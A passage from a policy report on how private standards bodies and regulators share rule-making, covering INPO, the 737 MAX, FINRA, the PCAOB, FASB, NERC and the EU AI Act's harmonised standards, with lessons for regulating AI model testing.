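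The FAA accepted DO-178C in an advisory circular in July 2013, about a year and a half after RTCA published it. The circular describes the standard as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. Because the circular is guidance, the FAA didn't have to amend a regulation, which probably helps explain why it moved faster than the NRC did with ASME's 2021 edition. RTCA had taken longer to update the standard, whose previous edition dated from 1992.

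### INPO, the inspector beside the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects US nuclear plants for compliance with federal rules, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects them for "excellence", which often means doing more than the rules require. Utilities created INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it.

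INPO and the industry write the performance objectives together. Teams then visit each plant, and many team members are on loan from other utilities. In 2006, utilities supplied more than 600 people for short assignments. The plant's owner receives a written report and a numerical rating. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, with an advisory council drawn mainly from outside the industry.

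INPO keeps its reports confidential, although the industry encourages plants to let the NRC read the results on site. If INPO discovers a defect that federal rules require a utility to report, it has to make sure that somebody reports it. Otherwise it tries not to be, or appear to be, an adviser to the NRC. The workplace safety regulator similarly offers small businesses consultants who don't pass violations on to enforcement staff. People are more likely to disclose their own problems when they won't be fined for doing so, but the public has to take the results on trust.

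INPO can't fine anyone or shut a plant, so it relies partly on embarrassment. Chief executives have to explain their plants' results to other chief executives, and one told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately". INPO can also bypass the chief executive and go directly to the utility's board. As a last resort it can suspend the utility's membership, though by 2007 it had never needed to. Suspension would make insurance harder to get, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's evaluations when deciding whether it can cover a plant.

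Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, every reactor licensee may have to help pay for a major accident at another licensee's reactor. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this gives operators a strong incentive to monitor one another. Even without the law, they would fear that one accident could turn the public against all of them.

By INPO's own figures, nuclear plants improved greatly after the early 1980s, when a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and radiation doses and industrial accidents among staff had both fallen by a factor of seven. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every operator joined INPO, which leaves no comparison group.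 In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive said that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit.

A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides more direct evidence. It modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. This supports a real effect on reliability, but it is weaker evidence about the rare, severe accidents that INPO exists to prevent.

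INPO has also missed at least one serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had caught the damage in time. INPO blamed a poor safety culture at the plant and wrote recommendations that every US nuclear station later adopted.

Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join, and many are still years from running a commercial plant. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its own oversight of small reactors. The NRC's chair has justified a plan to inspect plants less often by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument may be reasonable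 for utilities with decades of INPO visits behind them, but it is much weaker for companies that INPO has never visited.

### What the 737 MAX adds

Aviation has shown that it is risky for a regulator to rely on work it can't check. The FAA lets selected employees of some manufacturers approve parts of their own company's designs on its behalf. This delegated certification is quite different from delegated standard writing. The FAA and RTCA's critics can read the full text of an RTCA standard before the FAA accepts it, but it is possible that nobody outside Boeing will ever look closely at a Boeing safety assessment that a Boeing employee approves.

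The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers hadn't known that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development.

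The FAA office that supervised Boeing had a little over 40 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegation programme. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Staffing was one cause. Another was that two Boeing pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. A larger office might have been deceived too, though it would have had a better chance of noticing.

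The mistakes were in the specification for MCAS and in Boeing's assessment of the danger. The software standard, DO-178C, doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because it is mostly a way of checking that software meets its specification, and MCAS did what its designers had specified. Official guidance deserves some blame too. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault, and US accident investigators found this assumption consistent with FAA guidance.

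For AI, the government's ability to check test results matters most under proposals in which companies hire their own auditors or private verifiers judge whether a model is safe. A good standard for the biological test wouldn't help much if nobody in government had the time and skill to repeat some of the tests.

### What carries over to AI

The NRC's way of adopting standards would transfer fairly easily to AI. An AI agency could send staff to the committee that writes the biological test and then adopt the result with conditions, such as requiring testers to always switch off the model's safeguards. The difficulty would be hiring enough people who could tell when a condition was necessary.

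OMB expects agencies to give less scrutiny to mainly empirical standards for testing and measurement than to standards that involve more judgement. This assumes that people already know how to measure the thing being regulated, which is reasonable for the strength of steel. In the biological test, though, the choice of novices, tasks and scoring could decide whether a model looks dangerous, and experts still disagree about such choices. An AI agency should probably examine the test method as carefully as the limit.

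Incorporating AI tests directly into regulations looks like a mistake for now. Even the NRC's fast route took four months for changes that nobody seriously opposed, so if tests were revised quarterly, as Hassabis wants, the law would always be at least one version behind. An agency could instead require companies to test for biological misuse by a method it accepts, and keep the list of accepted methods in guidance, as the FAA does with DO-178C. Companies would be less certain about what the list will contain next year, and the agency would need staff to judge the alternatives they propose.

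An agency can't incorporate a secret test into a regulation, because federal law requires any incorporated document to be reasonably available to the people it affects. The agency could still incorporate a public description of how to run and score the test while keeping the questions out of the regulation.

DO-178C itself wouldn't carry over well to large language models, because it relies on engineers tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. A large language model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can trace an answer about viruses to a line in a specification. Its principle of requiring more evidence as the possible harm grows would still be useful.

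The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device more quickly if it closely resembles one already on the market. Each new version may differ only slightly from the last, but after enough versions the device can be quite unlike anything that regulators tested. Narayanan and colleagues apply this lesson to AI in their report on a 2022 workshop that their research centre, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, co-organised. AI developers also change their models repeatedly, and a small change in training can have effects that nobody predicted. The report therefore recommends that agencies decide in advance which changes to a system require a new test.

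One workshop presenter said that when an international standard gave banks a range of acceptable debt levels, they typically chose the riskiest level it allowed. This is a single expert's observation about banks, but an AI standard that asked for "between 20 and 200 hours" of testing would probably lead to many 20-hour tests.

INPO is the hardest example to copy. Its members share the cost of a major accident and an insurer that reads their inspection reports, and nuclear plants are difficult to build in secret. AI companies have some reason to watch each other, since they might all suffer if one of them caused a disaster. But they compete much more directly than the utilities did in 1979, when most had a local monopoly, so they would lose more by opening their models to a rival's engineers. New AI developers also appear far more often than new reactor operators, so an AI version of INPO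 would face from the beginning the trouble with start-ups that INPO has now.

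## What happens when a private standards body reports to a regulator?

INPO keeps its distance from the NRC, but Congress has tied other private rule-writers to their regulators much more closely. Four American examples have long records:

- FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.
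- The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting standards that US companies use to report their profits and debts.
- The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces standards that keep the high-voltage grid running.

The SEC supervises the three financial bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity and gas sales between states, supervises NERC.

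| | FINRA and the SEC | PCAOB and the SEC | FASB and the SEC | NERC and FERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board? | Brokerage firms elect some members and the board picks the rest; public members must outnumber industry ones | The SEC | The trustees of FASB's parent foundation | A committee representing NERC's members |
| Who pays? | Brokerage firms | Public companies and brokers | Public companies | Electricity users, through their utilities |
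| Who approves rules? | The SEC | The SEC | FASB itself | FERC |
| Can the regulator write the rule itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to write one |
| Who punishes? | FINRA or the SEC | The PCAOB or the SEC | The SEC | NERC, its regional partners or FERC |
| Who hears appeals? | A FINRA council, then the SEC, then the courts | The SEC, then the courts | Nobody at FASB; companies can fight an SEC penalty in court | FERC, then the courts |

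The SEC has the tightest control over the PCAOB. It appoints all five voting members and must approve the board's standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Preparing in Case PCAOB Is Eliminated*. The commission replaced the whole board in 2017, removed the chairman in 2021 and asked the next chair to leave in 2025, each time within a year of a new president taking office.

FASB has the most freedom. The SEC has legal authority over public companies' accounts, but it has accepted FASB's standards as authoritative since 1973 and doesn't vote on each one. It can still overrule FASB. In 1977 FASB told oil and gas companies to use a single method of accounting for the cost of unsuccessful wells. The next year the SEC refused to impose that method, and FASB suspended most of the standard.

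### From a FINRA filing to an SEC decision

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 sets out how the SEC handles a new FINRA rule:

1. FINRA's staff draft the rule, often after asking brokers and the public for comments, and FINRA's board approves it.
2. FINRA files the text with the SEC. It has to explain how the rule fits the securities laws and what burden it would put on competition.
3. The SEC sends a notice to the Federal Register within 15 days, and the public usually gets three weeks to comment.
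4. Within 45 days of publication, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens a longer review. It can give itself another 45 days to choose.
5. If it opens a longer review, it publishes its possible reasons for rejecting the rule and takes more comments. It must decide within 180 days of the original publication, or 240 if it extends the deadline.

If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Some filings, such as changes to fees or minor administrative rules, take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

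The SEC must approve any FINRA rule that is consistent with the Exchange Act, even if the commissioners would have preferred a different one. But SEC staff can raise objections early, and FINRA can amend or withdraw the filing, so the number of outright rejections is a poor measure of the SEC's influence.

The SEC also has to do its own analysis. In 2017 a federal appeals court sent back the SEC's approval of a plan from the Options Clearing Corporation, another private body under SEC supervision, because the agency had relied too heavily on the corporation's own case for the plan.

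One FINRA rule took three years to go from first filing to taking effect. It made it harder for brokers to have arbitrators delete customers' complaints from FINRA's public register, a process called expungement. FINRA filed the proposal in September 2020, withdrew it in May 2021 and filed a new version in July 2022. The SEC took the full 240 days allowed and approved it in April 2023, and the rule took effect that October.

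### From a FERC directive to a grid standard

FERC has less direct control over what NERC writes. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC approve a standard or return it to NERC for more work. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, but it can't draft the standard itself. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on a standard's content, though it owes NERC no deference on how the standard would affect competition.

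After FERC issues an order, a NERC committee gives the job to a drafting team, which publishes a draft for comment. The industry then votes. If the draft fails, the team can revise it and hold another ballot. If it passes, NERC's board adopts it and files it with FERC.

A standard that FERC approves binds the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. NERC can fine a company that breaks it, after giving the company a chance to be heard. The fine can't take effect until the 31st day after NERC reports it to FERC, and the company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review. FERC can also punish companies directly.

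FERC and NERC have long argued about this arrangement. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a 2010 Energy Law Journal article, describes FERC's complaints that NERC had ignored some of its directives and carried out others too slowly.

### How NERC weighs votes

NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) bases the process on ANSI's but changes it because the standards are compulsory. Voters belong to ten segments, which include transmission owners, regional grid operators, generators, electricity traders, governments, and large and small electricity users. Each segment's vote normally has the same weight, however many of its members vote.

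A draft needs to pass two tests. At least 75% of the people and organisations that signed up for the ballot must respond, and the weighted vote in favour must reach two-thirds. NERC calculates the weighted vote like this:

**Support = sum of (segment weight × segment's share of yes votes) ÷ sum of segment weights**

A segment that casts at least ten votes has a weight of 1. A segment that casts fewer gets 0.1 for each vote, so four votes give it a weight of 0.4. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without comments don't count.

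NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes a hypothetical ballot with 346 votes in favour and 116 against, which is 75% support in a simple count. Two segments cast no votes, so NERC adds up the shares in favour from the other eight, which total 5.491, and divides by eight. The result is 68.6%, and the standard passes narrowly.

Transmission owners cast 240 of those votes and grid operators cast ten, but each group has the same weight, so one grid operator's vote counts as much as 24 transmission owners' votes. Seven generators voted for the draft and ten voted against it. If those seven had also voted against it, the weighted vote would have dropped to 63.5% and the standard would have failed, even with 73% of all voters in favour.

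The formula stops the largest group from outvoting everyone else. It does less for electricity customers, who pay for NERC but rarely vote. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) found that the two segments for electricity users were chronically short of members and that four of the ten segments had never reached their full weight. The voting body's membership fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024.

### Four and a half years for a cold-weather standard

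In February 2021 extreme cold shut down power plants in Texas and nearby states. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). FERC pointed out that the industry had known since at least 2011 that plants needed to prepare for cold weather.

NERC filed revised emergency standards in June 2021, and FERC approved them in August. In November, a joint inquiry recommended further changes. NERC then wrote EOP-012, a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold. It requires owners to calculate how cold it could get at each plant and, unless they are exempt, make sure the plant can run at that temperature.

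NERC filed the first version in October 2022, 20 months after the blackouts. FERC approved it in February 2023 but told NERC to strengthen it within a year.

RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard* reported that more than 56% of the industry's weighted vote went against the revision in the first ballot. Utility Dive later reported that the revision still lacked enough support and that NERC's board might have to act on its own to meet FERC's deadline. NERC filed the revision on 16 February 2024, the day it was due.

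FERC approved that version too, in June 2024, and again ordered changes, this time giving NERC nine months to make them. It thought the grounds for exempting a plant were too vague and the deadlines for fixing problems too long.

The next draft won only 44.54% of the weighted vote, two percentage points more than in the previous ballot. On 10 January 2025 NERC (2025) announced that its board had used a special power to bypass the ballot. The board ordered a new draft and opened it to public comment for 45 days. NERC filed the result with FERC on 10 April, two weeks after the original deadline.

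FERC approved the standard on 18 September 2025. Under NERC's timetable it would not have taken effect until January, so FERC moved the start date to 1 October to cover the whole winter. FERC evidently can make a grid standard take effect sooner than NERC planned, even though it can't write one itself.

The process took more than four and a half years from the blackouts. FERC spent about 13 months of that reviewing the three versions of EOP-012, so most of the time went to the inquiry, drafting and ballots. Power plants had to follow the earlier versions while the argument continued. The final version still allows owners up to 48 months to install some kinds of new protection.

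The grid held up well in the storms of early 2026, although NERC's chief executive said that problems had brought the system "close to the edge". A joint review by FERC and NERC gave the cold-weather standards some of the credit, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026). The finding is encouraging, but FERC and NERC were judging their own rules, and they also credited better planning and emergency orders from the Energy Department.

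### NERC can move faster

In July 2026 FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year for "computational loads", which include AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines. These loads can destabilise the grid because their electricity use can change almost instantly. NERC had already proposed a fast timetable, and FERC made it compulsory (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026).

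The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would cover sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

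This took about four months from order to filing, although a NERC task force had been studying the problem since August 2024. Agreement helped, and it may also have helped that the new rules are aimed at data centres, while most of the voters come from the electricity industry. The cold-weather standard, by contrast, required many of the voters to spend money on their own plants.

NERC is also changing its process through a set of reforms that its board accepted in February 2026, as Mitchell reports in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. One reform would replace the large voting pools with a group of around 24 members, Curry writes in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development*. Some utilities worry that NERC is putting speed ahead of quality and that a group this small will lack their range of experience.

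### How well does FINRA discipline brokers?

The best-known evidence comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), which used FINRA's register to study the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's penalty. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

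Around half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people from the industry, so this rehiring looks like a weakness in its discipline. The study doesn't show that a government agency would have done better, because it has no comparison group of brokers under another regulator. The SEC could also have punished many of the same people.

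*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examines brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to remove complaints from the register. These brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so some of the deleted complaints were probably useful warnings. FINRA ran this system for years under SEC-approved rules before tightening them in 2023.

### Do PCAOB inspections improve audits?

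The evidence on the PCAOB is more favourable. Some countries used to block its inspectors from visiting local firms that audited US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

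Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how investors responded to unexpected earnings. Share prices reacted more strongly to these surprises after the PCAOB began inspecting a company's auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but they used different methods and both point to a benefit from inspections.

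The board was less effective at punishing what its inspectors found. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, reported in *How an Agency You've Never Heard Of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk* (2019) that inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits by the US arms of the four largest accounting firms over 16 years. In the same period, the board had brought 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff.

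The PCAOB also had trouble keeping its plans secret. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the board leaked lists of audits due for inspection to KPMG, one of those four firms, which had hired some of their former colleagues. KPMG could then recheck those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI standards body with secret tests, as Hassabis proposes, would face the same risk whenever a company hired one of its testers.

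### FASB under pressure from Congress

During the 2008 financial crisis, banks complained about fair-value accounting, which requires them to report certain assets at current market prices. They argued that the prices of mortgage securities had fallen far below what the securities were worth. Critics replied that the banks simply didn't want to admit their losses.

Congress ordered the SEC to study fair-value accounting. In December 2008 the SEC advised against suspending it but recommended clearer guidance for inactive markets and another look at how companies record losses on investments.

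On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman that Congress would act if FASB did not do so within weeks. FASB published proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comments and held its vote on 2 April, 21 days after the warning.

One change gave companies more room to use their own estimates when a market was inactive. The other changed how they reported losses on debt securities. Suppose a bank had paid $100 for a mortgage bond that now sold for $60, but the bank expected to lose only $10 from borrowers failing to pay. Under the old rule, the bank could have to deduct the whole $40 from its profits if the fall in value was lasting. Under the new rule, a bank that didn't expect to sell the bond would deduct $10 from profits and report the other $30 separately. FASB's board approved this change by three votes to two.

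The changes weren't all bad accounting, and the SEC had already recommended work in both areas. But the 21-day timeline is hard to explain without the threat from Congress. *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2010) found little evidence that the old rules had made the crisis much worse, which weakens the case for rushing.

FASB was vulnerable to legislators, who could change the law, even though it didn't depend on banks for its money or need the SEC to approve its standards.

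### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC. The House Financial Services Committee voted 30–22 along party lines for the plan, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). The full House passed it in May as part of a tax bill.

Supporters could point to overlap, because the SEC already shares responsibility for enforcement. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee* reported that Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee expected to save about $771 million over ten years. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Staff Gears Up to Absorb PCAOB Duties* (2025) puts the PCAOB's 2025 budget at about $400 million, so the savings would be roughly a fifth of its spending over ten years at that rate.

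Opponents of merging the PCAOB into the SEC thought it would disrupt inspections for years. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger* lists several of their arguments, including that the PCAOB's inspectors are experienced auditors who probably wouldn't accept lower government pay. Another is that China's 2022 agreement to allow inspections covers PCAOB employees but not US government staff, so the SEC might have to negotiate a new one. A private body can be useful partly because foreign governments find it easier to let its inspectors in.

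On 19 June 2025 the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the plan would need 60 votes, according to Flook, in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*. Republicans didn't have the votes, so Congress left the plan out of the final law.

The PCAOB survived, and in January 2026 the SEC approved its budget for the year (summarised in PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Audit Board's 2026 Budget and Fees*, 2026). But proposals to dismantle it were still under discussion that spring, according to Kim's *The Economic Risks of Dismantling the PCAOB* (2026).

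### What approval power gives a regulator

The power to approve rules lets a regulator block a bad one. It also gives the standards body a reason to ask what the regulator wants before submitting a rule, which may matter more than the formal decision.

A regulator that can't write a standard itself has limited power to get a good one written. FERC twice approved a cold-weather standard that it thought needed more work, because each version was better than the existing rules and sending it back would have delayed the improvement. It ordered another revision instead. The SEC has a stronger position with FINRA because it can write rules for brokers itself, although it then has to run its own rulemaking and find the staff to do it.

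A regulator that approves the text of a rule also learns little about how the standards body behaves afterwards. The SEC could have read every PCAOB standard without learning that someone was leaking inspection lists. A regulator needs to examine the body's work too, including the cases the body decides not to pursue.

Even without an extended review, a FINRA rule could take most of a quarter to go from filing to approval, which is too slow for the quarterly test revisions that Hassabis wants. A law could instead use FINRA's faster route, so that routine updates to the biological test would take effect on filing and the regulator would have 60 days to suspend them. Changes to the acceptable level of risk could still require full approval first.

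The law would also have to cover cases where AI companies vote against a test the regulator wants. NERC's board had the power to bypass the industry ballot for over a decade before first using it in 2024, on a standard for solar, wind and battery equipment. It needed the power again within months for the cold-weather standard. Without that power, the industry could have kept voting down a stronger standard each time FERC ordered one.

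## How does the European Union connect AI standards writers to its regulators?

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, connects standards to regulators in two ways. For high-risk AI systems, private standards bodies write the standards, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to give them legal effect. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. For general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice under the Commission's supervision. Tests of frontier models mostly fall under the Code, but the route for high-risk systems is much older and has far more case law.

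### How a high-risk standard gets legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act does the same. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves it to standards writers to work out what that means for hiring software.

The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards committees CEN and CENELEC. If they accept it, the work goes to JTC 21, the joint AI committee they set up in June 2021. National standards institutes send experts to its working groups and vote on the drafts, much as they do at ISO. During a public enquiry, people in the member countries can comment on a draft even if they don't belong to a standards institute.

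European Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings but don't vote or write the text. The Commission said in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers. Five came from the compliance unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The officials explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems that would otherwise lead the Commission to reject the finished standard.

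Officials then check the final text against the Act and the original request. Under their checklist, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and any tests in it must be reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried this check on all of JTC 21's drafts. They found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

If a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity: regulators assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but they don't get this presumption. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, they may also have to use an outside certifier designated by a national government instead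 of certifying their own product.

The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission's position is like FERC's on US grid standards. The Commission can ask for a standard and refuse to approve the result, but it considers that it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the drafters follow EU procedure and the text matches the law.

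### Three years for the first standard

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline it set. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final Act. JTC 21's slides for the Council of the EU give the new deadline as August 2026, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, gives August 2025. JTC 21 missed both dates for nearly all of the standards.

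The first of these standards was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Adoption came 38 months after the first request, and the citation took effect three months later.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that EN 18286's presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the Act, which is about a company's procedures. Other articles cover accuracy and training data, so a company could follow the standard perfectly and still have no presumption that its hiring software is accurate or that its training data are suitable. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is therefore rather too strong.

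As of October 2026, JTC 21 was still working on the rest of the standards the Commission had requested. According to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, but the published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

JTC 21 couldn't simply copy ISO's work. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because the two texts mean different things by "risk". ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation chooses its own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's fundamental rights. A bank could manage the first kind of risk well by making sure that its lending software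 never loses money, whatever the software does to applicants. JTC 21 also declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

In October 2025, to speed up standards development, CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft without the usual final vote if national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. The committee then holds comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it begins preparing immediately. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. This saves time, but if a trade union pointed out a mistake during the enquiry, the uncorrected clause could still gain legal effect a few months later, unless the Commission refused to cite the standard.

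### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements meant.

EU legislators postponed both dates in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The rules for hiring, credit and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The late standards were one reason for the delay, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)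 adds that some countries had been slow to set up their national authorities.

The Commission's first version of the Omnibus would have made the start of the rules depend on the standards being available, with the later dates as a backstop. The final law has only fixed dates. This seems the better choice, because the first version would have given a committee that includes companies some control over when those companies had to obey the law. But if JTC 21 is late again, the rules will start without the standards.

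### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write technical rules itself, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. It can do this if two conditions hold:

- The standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request's terms, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights.
- The Commission hasn't cited a standard that covers the requirement, and doesn't expect to within a reasonable period.

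When the Commission drafts a common specification, it has to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, academics and civil society. A committee of national governments then votes on the draft. Companies that don't follow the specification must show that their own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it repeals the specification.

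CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the first condition appears to hold for most of the requested standards. But in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use the power. It said that it valued the consensus of industry and other groups, and that it might publish guidance to fill the gaps instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The fallback gives the Commission an option that FERC lacks, though it is hard to know how seriously JTC 21 takes it. A dozen officials can review drafts but would probably struggle to write a replacement for each one, and companies would need the text well before December 2027.

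### What the EU's courts have decided

Three judgments of the EU Court of Justice shape this system, although none of them is about AI.

The first case began when James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors cracked, and the builder sued the supplier. The stone was subject to a European standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written. In 2016 the EU court ruled that it could, because a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law. The judges relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including its duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

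The court also decided that the presumption of conformity didn't bind the Irish courts in a contract dispute between a buyer and a seller. An AI company that follows a cited standard could therefore still lose a contract dispute with a customer.

In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the court ruled for the non-profits because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

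The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose cited standards, but argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions aren't law and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026 and the public has a right to see it, but the records of how it was written can stay private.

The oldest of the three judgments, *Meroni*, is from 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged its bill and won. The court decided that an EU institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but can't delegate wide discretion to make policy. In 2014 the court accepted fairly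 broad powers for an EU financial agency because the law had limited them precisely.

Lawyers disagree about whether *Meroni* applies to harmonised standards. Critics argue that JTC 21 makes policy whenever it settles a question legislators left open. Defenders reply that nobody has to follow the standards, which have no legal effect until the Commission checks and cites them.

When it answers questions about *James Elliott*, the Commission points to its close supervision, a defence that is only as strong as the supervision itself. It also insists that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies. These positions are compatible because the Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard without rewriting it. But refusing would be very difficult late in 2027, with companies waiting and no replacement ready.

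### Should private committees decide questions about rights?

Some seemingly technical choices in an AI standard are judgments about what is fair. Suppose hiring software screens 100 men and 100 women for a job that requires a licence, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have one. A program that picks exactly the licence holders passes a test for equal error rates because it makes no mistakes in either group, but it fails a test for equal selection rates because it picks men twice as often. Engineers can calculate both results, but they have no special authority to decide which one should matter in law.

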